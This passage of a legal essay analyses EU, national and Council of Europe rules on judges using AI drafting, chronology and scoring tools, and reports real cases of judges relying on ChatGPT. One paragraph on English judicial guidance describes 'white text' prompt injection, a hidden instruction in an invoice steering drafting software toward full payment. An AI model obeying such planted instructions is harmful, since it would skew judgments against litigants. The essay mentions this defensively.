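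The same objection applies to tools that the Commission leaves out entirely. In the invented rent case at the start, the tenant owed €400 or €800 after a 20% rent reduction, depending on whether the judge believed the landlord's repair invoice. A single chronology entry, "31 January: heating repaired", could double what the tenant has to pay.

The European Commission would place a chronology tool outside the high-risk category only if it organises the evidence without evaluating it. An entry that accepted the landlord's version would not meet this condition. But the classification depends on what the provider intends, and no provider intends its chronology to take the landlord's side, so the tool would remain outside the high-risk rules even if it regularly made this mistake. The Commission accepts a similar result for transcription. It acknowledges that inaccurate transcripts may affect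 fundamental rights but does not consider this enough to make a transcription tool high-risk.

Search tools can also influence a judgment by leaving out a precedent that favours one side. Such an omission is harder to catch than a bad draft, because a draft contains a conclusion the judge can disagree with.

The court presidents draw the line mostly where the Commission does. Their "red line" is where AI begins to prejudge a case by weighing evidence, applying legal rules to the facts, exercising discretion or making predictions with direct legal consequences. They are also cautious about AI drafts, which can trigger, narrow or anchor a judge's thinking even when the judge formally decides. But they recommend software for overviews, timelines and finding patterns in mass claims. They write that much of the time in court work goes on reading and organising files rather than applying the law,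 so software can help most with those tasks.

The best argument against extending the high-risk category to every tool that might influence a judge is that a court would need documentation, instructions, trained overseers and an impact assessment even for a program that only finds words in a transcript. The European Commission describes the short list of high-risk uses as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens. The size of the burden is still uncertain because few of the technical standards that would help providers comply are ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

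The comparison should also include how judges work without the software. A judge with 3,000 diesel appeals will skim files, copy passages from earlier cases and overlook details. Older search engines also miss precedents. If stricter rules led courts to abandon a fairly accurate extraction tool, car owners could wait years longer for judgments with just as many errors.

This argument works better for some tools than for others. A transcript can be compared with the recording, and anyone who attended the hearing can notice a mistake. If a search misses a precedent, the lawyer whose case it supports has a strong reason to cite it. But a judge can discover that software has wrongly marked a fact as undisputed only by rereading both sides' pleadings, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Summaries have the same problem because a reader cannot tell from a summary what it leaves out. The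 law could reasonably classify these two functions, but not transcription or ordinary search, as high-risk.

Courts can also reduce the risk without changing a tool's classification. The court presidents recommend direct links to sources and a visible account of the software's intermediate steps, whether or not the system is legally high-risk. In the rent case, the entry for 31 January would link to the landlord's invoice, and the judge would see that it proves only that the landlord issued a bill, not that the flat was warm. The safeguard costs little to build but takes time to use. A panel with thousands of appeals would have to decide how many links its judges should open, and it could use some of the hours OLGA saves for that checking.

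## The Schufa judgment: when following a machine counts as an automated decision

Courts will not have to follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight before December 2027, but the GDPR already applies to them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Parton and colleagues expect A.I.A.Co. to avoid this restriction because judge and machine decide together. About a year after they wrote, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected a similar argument from the German credit agency SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the Schufa judgment. Its reasoning could apply to a judge who routinely adopts a program's figure, although courts differ from banks in ways that weaken the comparison.

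### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

Automated decisions are lawful in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data, when the person has explicitly consented, and when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Only authorisation by law looks usable for a court. Marco Rossi, the tenant of the sports centre in Bari, has no contract with the court. His consent would be doubtful too, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and he cannot take his dispute to a different court.

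A state that wanted software to decide rent cases would therefore need a law with safeguards for the people affected. Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. That paragraph does not cover decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that an authorising law must include at least the same rights. The law must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination.

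### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

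The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender could not provide one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

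The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability. The calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Treating the score as only a preparatory step would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

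The CJEU treated the score itself, rather than the lender's later refusal, as the automated decision. It therefore did not have to examine what the bank's employees did, and their involvement was no defence for SCHUFA. The judgment sets no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 70% of cases would be.

On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw wider consequences. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems, which also often do the preparatory work for a decision.

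### A judge who adopts the proposed figure

Suppose A.I.A.Co. proposes an 18% rent reduction for Rossi and the judge orders exactly that. Before the Schufa judgment, Article 22 would naturally have been read as Parton and colleagues claim, so the decision would not have been solely automated because a judge signed the order. Rossi's lawyer could now argue that the 18% was itself the decision. The program calculated it automatically from facts about his finances, even if a person had typed them in. It also clearly affects him, since each percentage point is worth €56 a month. The outcome would depend on whether the judge drew strongly on the proposal.

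The paper's main argument that Article 22 does not apply is that the judge can always depart from the program's figure. But SCHUFA's customers were also free to lend to someone with a low score, and this did not help the agency because they hardly ever did so. The argument is therefore sound for a judge who settles on a percentage before checking it against the program, but doubtful if judges regularly take their percentage from the screen. The software is the same in both cases, so its developers cannot promise that a court using it will stay outside Article 22.

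Decisions made according to equity are especially at risk of counting as automated. A conscientious judge might read the whole file, find that Rossi deserves a reduction, and still take the percentage from the program because the law doesn't provide one. The answer to the question that brought Rossi to court would then have come from the program, even though the judge did most of the work.

Proving reliance would be difficult. If judges order the proposed figure in 90% of cases, they may be copying it, or the proposals may be good. A court could test this by having some judges choose a percentage before they see the proposal. If their choices matched the proposal much less often than their colleagues' did, that would be good evidence that the colleagues were relying on it.

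### Why a court is not a bank

A bank can often refuse a loan without explaining how it weighed the application. A judge hears both parties and must justify the result, and an appeal court can change it. The CJEU was troubled that nobody could explain the score to OQ. These safeguards reduce that problem in court, and A.I.A.Co.'s open code and explanations of each percentage would reduce it further. This is a good reason to treat courts differently from banks, as long as the judge's reasons explain the amount. If they only listed Rossi's losses, he would know little more about the 18% than OQ knew about her score.

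The CJEU also emphasised that OQ's case involved three parties: the agency, the lender and the borrower. A judge who uses a figure from a university's system is in a similar position to the lender. If the justice ministry builds the program and the courts run it themselves, no outside agency holds the missing information, which weakens the argument for treating the proposal as a separate decision. Rossi would then do better to argue that the judgment itself was solely automated because the judge contributed nothing to it.

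Many parties to commercial disputes cannot use Article 22, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. In the sample file that Parton and colleagues reproduce, Rossi is a private individual, but the landlord, Ente Alfa, is an organisation. An 18% reduction would cost Ente Alfa €9,072 over nine months. If the judge had copied the figure, only Rossi could complain of an automated decision. If Rossi had run the sports centre through a company, neither side could. Article 22 is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about how judges should use software, whereas the duty to give reasons at least protects both parties.

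Enforcement would also differ. OQ began with a complaint to a data protection authority, but under Article 55(3) of the GDPR these authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. In a 2022 Dutch case, the CJEU interpreted "judicial capacity" broadly enough to cover a court giving journalists access to case documents. Choosing a rent reduction is much more central to a judge's work. The court would still have to obey Article 22, but Rossi would have to raise any breach on appeal or with whichever judicial body oversees data protection in his country's courts. The GDPR has no rule on whether a judgment reached in breach of Article 22 is invalid, so national procedure would decide that.

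The Schufa reasoning may offer him another route. If producing the figure counts as the decision, the producer must comply with Article 22. Because a university or software company is not a court, an authority could investigate one that ran the system for its own purposes, as SCHUFA ran its scoring. But suppliers to courts usually process data on the court's behalf and under its instructions, and an authority would probably have to treat that processing as the court's own.

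### When a judge's involvement is only nominal

The Schufa judgment leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The best-known answer is in guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

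A judge always has the authority, but competence raises the same doubts as under the AI Act. The most demanding requirement is considering all the relevant data, which means reading the pleadings and the landlord's evidence, because the program shows only the facts that someone chose to enter. A judge who only checked that the 18% matched those facts would have verified the calculation without considering the case.

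A judge who reads Rossi's file, considers whether the tax credit already covers most of his loss, and concludes that 18% is right has been genuinely involved, even without changing the figure. The signed order would not show this, so a court that wanted to prove it would need records of when the judge opened the documents, whether the judge had noted a figure beforehand, and how often judges departed from the proposals. Under the guidelines, organisations should similarly record in their data protection impact assessments how far humans are involved and at what stage.

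The guidelines, which are not binding, focus on the human's contribution to the final decision, whereas in Schufa the CJEU examined the score's influence on that decision. A judge who studies every file but nearly always adopts the proposed percentage would probably pass the guidelines' test, but under the Schufa reasoning the percentage could still be an automated decision. Having judges choose a figure before they see the program's would help a court under both tests.

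### The explanation a person can demand

If Article 22 applies, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what that means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The information the agency later gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained the assessment properly, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and the customer sued again.

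The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

By this standard, publishing A.I.A.Co.'s code would not give Rossi an adequate explanation, because he could not be expected to follow 100 decision trees. The counterfactuals the developers tested in their survey come much closer, but they would explain only the program's proposal. If the judge had lowered it from 18% to 15%, the judge would have to explain the difference.

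The credit agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. A company that sold drafting software to courts could therefore not withhold its method from the authority or court, though the parties might see only part of it.

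The GDPR right to an explanation already applies, while the corresponding right in the AI Act probably does not yet. But the GDPR right is narrower, because it applies only if the decision is solely automated. A judge who was influenced by a proposal without drawing strongly on it would owe Rossi no explanation under the GDPR. Member states can also restrict this right in order to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

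### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Its text would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed and would relax the exception for contracts. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The contract exception is of little use to courts, so a state that wanted to automate judgments would still need a law with safeguards.

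The change may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states appeared to have removed it in an early compromise, though their final position could differ. They agreed on that position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which it should do in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The present Article 22 continues to apply until Parliament and the member states agree on a new text.

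## Rules that reserve the decision to the judge: Italy, Spain, England and the Council of Europe

Statutes in Italy and Spain reserve civil judgments to a judge, which no article of the AI Act does. Judges in England and Wales, which are outside the EU, follow guidance from their own leadership, and the Council of Europe has issued guidelines for its member states. All four sets of rules allow software to help a judge but not to replace one. They differ on how much the judge must read, whether the parties learn about the software, and whether a careless judge risks discipline. None of them invalidates a judgment on the ground that the judge relied too heavily on a draft.

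As a test, suppose a program drafts a judgment on the garage's claim, with reasons, ordering the customer to pay €1,400 of the €2,000 repair bill. The judge reads the draft for two minutes, finds it sensible and signs it without opening the invoice or the customer's written defence.

### Italy: a statute and a council's recommendations

Italy's AI statute, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Parlamento italiano, 2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 15 reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. "Magistrate" covers prosecutors as well as judges.

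Article 15 leaves other uses to the Ministry of Justice. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (Iannone, 2026) explains that the ministry regulates AI that organises court services, simplifies judicial work or performs ancillary administrative tasks. For a transitional period, the ministry also decides which systems the courts may use. "Simplifying judicial work" is the difficult category because the statute does not explain where simplification ends. A summary of the customer's defence, for example, simplifies the judge's work but also affects how the judge assesses the facts.

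The Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), the council that governs Italian judges and prosecutors, has tried to draw that line. Its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), adopted two days before the statute took effect, do not have the force of law. They allow magistrates to use AI to help find precedents and prepare drafts, provided that they check the output and remain fully responsible. The recommendations are still in force, according to the CSM's update of 22 July 2026, *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2026).

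The update lets magistrates use Microsoft's Copilot on court documents as an experiment, but only to analyse and reconstruct a case, not to assess it legally. They must use the ministry's protected version, write structured prompts and have suitable training. The process must include a checkpoint that stops the work until the magistrate validates the output. The CSM prohibits using AI to formulate the operative part of a ruling, which states who must pay what, and entrusting AI with the drafting of rulings.

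Under the newly permitted uses, Copilot may compare the parties' positions to identify what they dispute and what they have to prove. This is close to what divided German lawyers, who disagreed about software that marks facts as disputed or undisputed. If Copilot reports that the customer objects only to the price, the judge may never ask whether the car still makes the noise. Iannone, a judge at the Naples court of appeal, accepts that arranging a file can influence how a judge first sees the case. She proposes that the software link each statement to its source and flag gaps and contradictions. That would help a judge who follows the links, but the judge in the example would not have followed them.

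That judge has already departed from the CSM's recommendations, because a program wrote the ruling. Whether the judge has also breached Article 15 is less clear. On a formal reading, the decision stayed with the judge, who adopted the ruling by signing it. But Article 15 separately reserves the assessment of facts and evidence to the judge, and this judge never looked at the evidence. The formal reading would give that requirement little effect, so the stricter reading is more convincing. Iannone interprets the 2026 update just as strictly, saying that a human must in practice understand the file and weigh the evidence, and that a final signature is not enough.

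For the same reason, she warns that a checkpoint can become a formality. A button marked "continue" would have delayed our judge by only a second. She would require a verifiable action, such as comparing an extracted fact with its source or correcting the fact.

The CSM openly acknowledges the faults of Copilot, the tool it has allowed. In the cataloguing exercise of April 2026, Copilot invented a municipality even though it was working on a closed set of documents and had explicit instructions to use nothing else. It has also produced fictitious links, and it tends to give a firm answer where the documents do not support one. The council concluded that standard Copilot is not an adequate long-term solution for the courts and asked for a dedicated system with traceable sources. Iannone sensibly concludes that a magistrate should not have to compensate alone for faults that the designers ought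 to have prevented.

### Spain: automated acts and assisted drafts

Spain permits the drafting that Italy's council rules out. Royal Decree-Law 6/2023, which has the force of a statute, distinguishes automated acts, which a computer may perform alone, from assisted acts, which a person must validate (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023, consolidated text).

Under Article 56, a suitably programmed system can carry out procedural steps and simple decisions without human intervention in each case, as long as they require no legal interpretation. Examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies, sending a case to the archive and declaring a judgment final. The courts' systems must make it possible to identify these acts as automated, to trace, justify and reverse them, and to perform them without automation.

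Even a short list like this contains a difficult case. A computer can calculate from a date when the time for an appeal runs out and the judgment becomes final. But if the customer says the court sent the judgment to an old address, someone has to decide whether that period ever began. This is a question of law, so the software would have to detect the objection and pass the file to a person. The list is also open-ended, so the condition about legal interpretation has to keep contested judgments out of the category.

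Article 57 covers assisted acts, in which the system generates all or part of a draft that may support a ruling. The draft becomes a ruling only when the competent person validates the final text under their own responsibility. Judges validate judgments, while prosecutors and the courts' legal officers validate documents within their own powers. The system may generate a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it.

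These rules would rule out the justice ministry's plan to send the €1,400 order directly to the parties while an official watched the statistics. They also require the human who approves a judgment to be a judge, a point the White Paper left open. But Article 57 does not define validation. The judge in the example requested the draft, could have changed it, and then signed it, which seems to be enough.

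Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, added a standard of care in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which took effect on 30 January 2026. The instruction binds judges under the law on the judiciary. They must give every AI draft a "personal, complete and critical" review and may not put AI-generated text into a ruling without one.

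A judge who spends two minutes reading the draft has reviewed it personally, but hardly critically. Whether the review is complete depends on whether the judge has to review only the draft or also the case file. A judge could read every line of the draft carefully and still not know that the invoice charges for a part the garage never fitted. The instruction separately forbids judges to delegate the assessment of evidence, so the better interpretation is that they must compare the draft with the file. The instruction would be clearer if it stated this requirement.

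The instruction also prohibits judges from using outputs that "directly or indirectly" condition their freedom of judgment, which is too broad to apply literally. Any proposed amount could do that, since a judge who has seen a proposal of €1,400 will find it harder to arrive at €900. But the instruction expressly permits drafts, so the council must have meant something narrower, perhaps pressure to follow the software.

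The council also declared that AI drafts used by judges never count as automated decisions. This looks like an attempt to prevent Article 22 of the GDPR from applying to these drafts, but after the Schufa judgment a national council cannot guarantee that.

Judges may use only the systems that the public authorities or the council supply, except that they can use other tools to study publicly available material. They must never enter case data into those tools. The council audits the quality of the authorities' systems, which gives the judiciary some control over software that the executive provides. The authorities are developing several tools to draft judgments, and the council has set conditions for one intended for commercial courts.

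A Spanish draft law of March 2025 would go further by making the data protection directorate of the judiciary's governing council the market surveillance authority for high-risk court software. A body within the judiciary could then examine the software's logs, although judges might still worry that the council could see how they work.

### England and Wales: reading the documents

The English rules have less legal force but contain the most useful sentence for the example. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) states, "Judges must always read the underlying documents." The judge who never opened the invoice did not follow this instruction. The guidance adds that AI cannot replace a judge's direct engagement with the evidence and that judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

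This rule is better than a duty to review the draft, because only someone who knows the file can notice what the draft omits. It also protects against deliberate manipulation. The guidance warns judges about "white text", hidden instructions that software can read but people cannot see. If the garage's invoice contained a hidden instruction to recommend payment in full, the draft might still read well, but a judge who had read the customer's defence would at least have a reason to doubt it.

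The guidance lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task, but a summary saves much less time if the judge must also read the full text. The summary can still help a judge find a passage or return to a case after several weeks. If applied to Stuttgart's diesel appeals, the requirement to read the full text would remove much of the benefit that courts expect from such tools.

The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots did not produce convincing reasoning. That reason is based on the chatbots of 2025 and weakens as models improve. The duty to read the documents is likely to last longer because it does not depend on the quality of the software.

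English judges have had an official AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on their devices since at least April 2025, when the judiciary announced it in its guidance (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October 2026, sets out how the courts should adopt further tools. Its approach is "cautious but positive", and AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them. The statement is mainly for senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on new technology, while the guidance covers how individual judges should behave.

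Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. According to the text quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every output used in judicial work. Verification is the important addition because a judge could approve a draft just by signing it. To verify the draft, the judge must check it against other material, which in the repair case means the invoice and the defence.

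The courts have piloted AI for tasks such as transcription, summaries, chronologies and document analysis, and have tested how much human checking the results need. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess new products before judges use them. This involves judges earlier than in Italy, where the statute leaves the choice of systems to the ministry. Approved tools must keep their data in the United Kingdom and have web access disabled.

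### The Council of Europe: user control and a human judge

In December 2018 the Council of Europe's commission CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The last of its five principles is "under user control", where users include both professionals and litigants. Professionals such as judges should be able to review the data behind a result and should not be bound by that result. Litigants should be told whether AI has processed their case, and should be able to object so that a court hears them directly.

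The right to object goes beyond the Italian, Spanish and English rules. A customer who used it could insist that the judge start from the file instead of the draft. But the charter is soft law, so the customer could enforce the right in a national court only if national law contained a similar one.

CEPEJ has since written more detailed rules for language models and similar tools, the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). It adopted them at its plenary meeting on 4 and 5 December 2025 and issued the final text on 19 December. They are not binding either. In a CEPEJ survey two months earlier, 46% of the 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and editing. About three-quarters of these mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, although the guidelines recommend tools built for courts.

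The guidelines call for "meaningful access to a human judge" and a ban on the total automation of judicial decisions. The ban would rule out a judgment issued by software alone, even if a party could appeal to a judge. Without the ban, a government might argue that the right to appeal provides the required access.

Judges should review an AI output thoroughly before using it in a decision, but our judge did not. The guidelines describe how a judge impressed by the software's apparent accuracy stops consulting the original sources. They call this the "bubble effect" and recommend training to prevent it.

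CEPEJ also tries to make disagreement easier. A judge should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and never has to justify departing from one. A judge who awards the garage €900 would have to explain that amount, as in any judgment, but not why the suggested €1,400 was wrong. By contrast, a judge who departs from the usual amount in the Milan compensation tables must give reasons. CEPEJ also says designers should not try to make the models as persuasive as possible.

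Some of the other recommendations conflict with these. One is that judges should not need to activate the system, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. A draft might then be waiting when the judge first opens the case, which would make it difficult to form an independent view. Spain's rule that the judge must ask for the draft is better. CEPEJ also accepts only "interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes". Taken literally, this would exclude the large language models that the guidelines are about.

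The guidelines recommend that software should propose drafts only in the last phase of adoption and only in highly standardised procedures. Suitable pilots include orders for payment and small claims in which all the evidence is in documents. The repair case might qualify if it depended only on the invoice, but it would be a poor choice if someone needed to inspect the car.

### Whether the parties find out

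The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Legal force | AI-written judgments | Duty to tell the parties | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The statute binds, the CSM's recommendations do not | The CSM rules out entrusting AI with the drafting | None in Article 15 | None in Article 15 |
| Spain | The decree-law and the instruction both bind | Allowed after a full review by the judge | None expressly for drafts | Possible liability of the judge |
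| England and Wales | Official guidance and policy, not statute | AI must not displace the judge's reasoning | Generally none | None in the guidance |
| Council of Europe | Not binding | Drafts only in standardised procedures, at a late stage | Yes, under the guidelines | Special remedies and state liability |

The customer would probably not learn about the draft in any of the three countries. In Spain, the courts' systems must be able to identify an automated act as such, so the customer could discover that a computer had numbered the pages of the file, but Article 57 has no matching rule for a computer that drafted the judgment. Article 58 requires public and objective decision criteria for both kinds of act. A lawyer who suspected that the judge had used a drafting program could rely on that requirement to ask how the program works.

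English judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. On this view, AI resembles a judicial assistant whose help the parties never hear about. Witnesses and experts may soon face a stricter rule, as the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, wants them to declare to the court when they use AI in their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

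There is good reason to treat witnesses differently from judges, because a witness statement is evidence of what one person remembers, and a program that improves the wording can damage that evidence. A judgment depends on reasons that anyone can compare with the file. This defence of a judge's silence about using AI works if the judge used it for a chronology and then wrote the judgment. It is much weaker if the program wrote the judge's reasons, because the parties will assume that the reasons record what the judge thought.

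CEPEJ takes the opposite position and gives the parties a right to know which elements of a ruling AI helped to produce. The right is useful because it covers specific elements. If the court disclosed that software had drafted the paragraphs on the invoice, the customer's lawyer would know where to look for a mistake, whereas the customer would learn nothing from the same notice in every judgment that "the court may use AI".

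Disclosure also has drawbacks. Losing parties might appeal merely because a program was involved, and judges might avoid a helpful tool to escape suspicion. Limiting the duty to drafts, proposed outcomes and assessments of evidence would prevent most of these problems, because a judge would not have to report a spelling check. The AI Act will eventually require courts in Italy and Spain, but not in England, to tell individuals about high-risk systems that help to decide their cases.

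### What happens to the judge and the judgment

Of the national rules, only Spain's instruction mentions the judge's liability. A breach can lead to whatever liability the law on the judiciary provides. This makes the duty of critical review more than advice, but a disciplinary authority would first need evidence that a review was too short.

In Italy it is less certain whether a judge can be disciplined for misusing AI. Sanlorenzo (2026), in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*, stresses that only a statute can create a disciplinary offence, so ignoring the CSM's recommendations is not an offence in itself. Existing offences include serious breaches of law through inexcusable negligence and improperly entrusting one's own tasks to others. A disciplinary court would have to decide whether "others" can include software.

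Lawyers already face clearer penalties than judges for failing to check AI output. Iannone describes a criminal case of June 2026 in which Italy's Court of Cassation held that citing AI-invented precedents without checking them justifies a higher financial penalty when an appeal is inadmissible. Using AI did not excuse the lawyer, who kept full control of the document. Iannone applies the same principle of responsibility to courts, but a judge who signs an unchecked draft does not face an equivalent automatic penalty.

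Disciplining the judge would not get the customer the €1,400 back. Because none of the rules invalidates the judgment, the customer has to rely on the ordinary grounds of appeal. If the draft overlooked the argument that the noise had continued, an appeal might well succeed, just as it might if a judge had overlooked the argument without using any software. If the draft answered every argument, the customer might have nothing to appeal against except how the judge had worked.

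An English precedent suggests this would be difficult. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), the trial judge had copied almost the whole judgment from one side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised this but upheld the result because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the other side's case. Copying from a program might lead to the same outcome. In Italy, a judgment is void if its reasons are missing or only apparent, but text from a language model rarely has such an obvious gap. In Spain, the parties generally cannot appeal the judgment in a money claim of €3,000 or less, so a careful first reading may be the customer's only protection.

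The CEPEJ guidelines recommend special procedures for challenging decisions influenced by AI, and they would make the state responsible for harm caused by the systems' errors. They do not specify what a party would have to prove. A workable rule might let the customer ask an appeal court to examine how the judge had used the software. If nobody had read the evidence, another judge would decide the claim again.

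Such a rule would depend on records. Iannone proposes that courts keep the prompts, outputs and checks for significant uses of AI, but prohibit anyone from using them to profile a judge's productivity or style. An appeal court could respect that limit by opening only the record of the disputed case. In the garage's claim, it would find that the judge signed the draft two minutes after it was produced, without opening the invoice.

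## Judges who used chatbots in civil cases

A Dutch judge asked ChatGPT for facts and used them to calculate damages. A Colombian judge asked it legal questions and copied the answers into a judgment. In the United States, two federal judges issued rulings containing errors that came from AI tools their staff had used. A judge formally made each of these decisions, so someone was answerable for the result, but that did not ensure that anyone had checked the software's output. The parties apparently had no chance to comment on that output before the ruling.

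### How long a solar panel lasts

On 7 June 2024, a judge at the Gelderland court in the Netherlands decided a dispute between two neighbours. One had added a floor to his house, and the other claimed that this had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. To calculate the loss in money, the judge needed to know how long the panels would last and what their electricity was worth.

The judge took both figures at least partly from ChatGPT. In the ruling, quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024), the judge estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years on average and settled on 27.5. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (2025), an article by the Amsterdam legal scholars van Duin and Rietveld, reports that the judge also relied on ChatGPT in finding that damaged insulation could not be reused.

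The estimate of 27.5 years is plausible, but some experts think that panels can last 40 years. Suppose, using invented figures, that the new floor deprived the owner of €200 worth of electricity a year and that the panels were 13 years old when the neighbour built it. Over the panels' remaining life, the owner would lose €2,900 if their lifespan is 27.5 years and €5,400 if it is 40 years.

The judge chose the figure and gave the judgment, but it is unclear whether anyone checked ChatGPT's answer. A court spokesman told the Dutch press that ChatGPT was one of several sources and not the decisive one. Van Duin and Rietveld point out that the ruling does not name the other sources or give the version of ChatGPT or the question the judge asked. ChatGPT could not yet search the internet, so its answer had no web source that anyone could look up.

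### The neighbours' right to comment

Dutch civil judges may not add facts that the parties have not put forward, unless the facts are generally known. Drawing on their experience as staff lawyers at a Dutch court, Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026) explain in *AI en rechtspraak* that a fact is not generally known merely because someone can find it in a public source, and they would apply the same rule to a chatbot's answer. The lifespan of a solar panel made in 2009, for example, is not something most people know.

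The parties also have a right to respond to any information that reaches the judge, including when the judge estimates damages, which Dutch law allows if the exact loss is uncertain. According to *Judge uses ChatGPT*, a note from the Dutch law firm FLIB, the judge made the estimate after the hearing, while writing the judgment. The neighbours therefore seem to have first seen the 27.5-year figure in the ruling.

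Dutch lawyers disagree about whether asking the neighbours to comment on ChatGPT's answer would have solved the problem. Some compare the judge's use of ChatGPT to googling a fact, and would accept the answer if the parties had been able to debate it. Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison because a chatbot's answer cannot be traced to a verifiable source. In their view, the court would have been asking the neighbours to comment on an arbitrary amount.

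They are right that the neighbours could not have examined ChatGPT's reasoning, but a chance to comment would still have helped. If the judge had announced a plan to use 27.5 years, the owner could have produced the manufacturer's data sheet or an expert's letter. The court would then have had real evidence, even if its first figure came from ChatGPT. Beekhof and de Kluiver suggest a simpler solution, that judges ask the parties for missing facts at the hearing or order them to supply documents. This might remove the need for a chatbot.

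Current chatbots can search the internet and link to their sources, but Van Duin and Rietveld maintain that a chatbot's answer is not an original source. A judge therefore has good reason to open the linked page, show it to the parties and cite it instead of the chatbot.

The right to comment is much weaker when a judge uses AI without disclosing it. Beekhof and de Kluiver give the example of a dispute over a defective car that has been to a garage several times. A language model analysing the file might add that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such cases usually do, even though neither party said so. The judge might then treat the complaint as established, and the seller would not know that it came from the software. In the Gelderland case, people could criticise the use of ChatGPT only because the judge had disclosed it. According to CMS's *Dutch lower court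 uses GenAI in a ruling* (2025), a court spokesperson acknowledged that other judges may have used ChatGPT without saying so.

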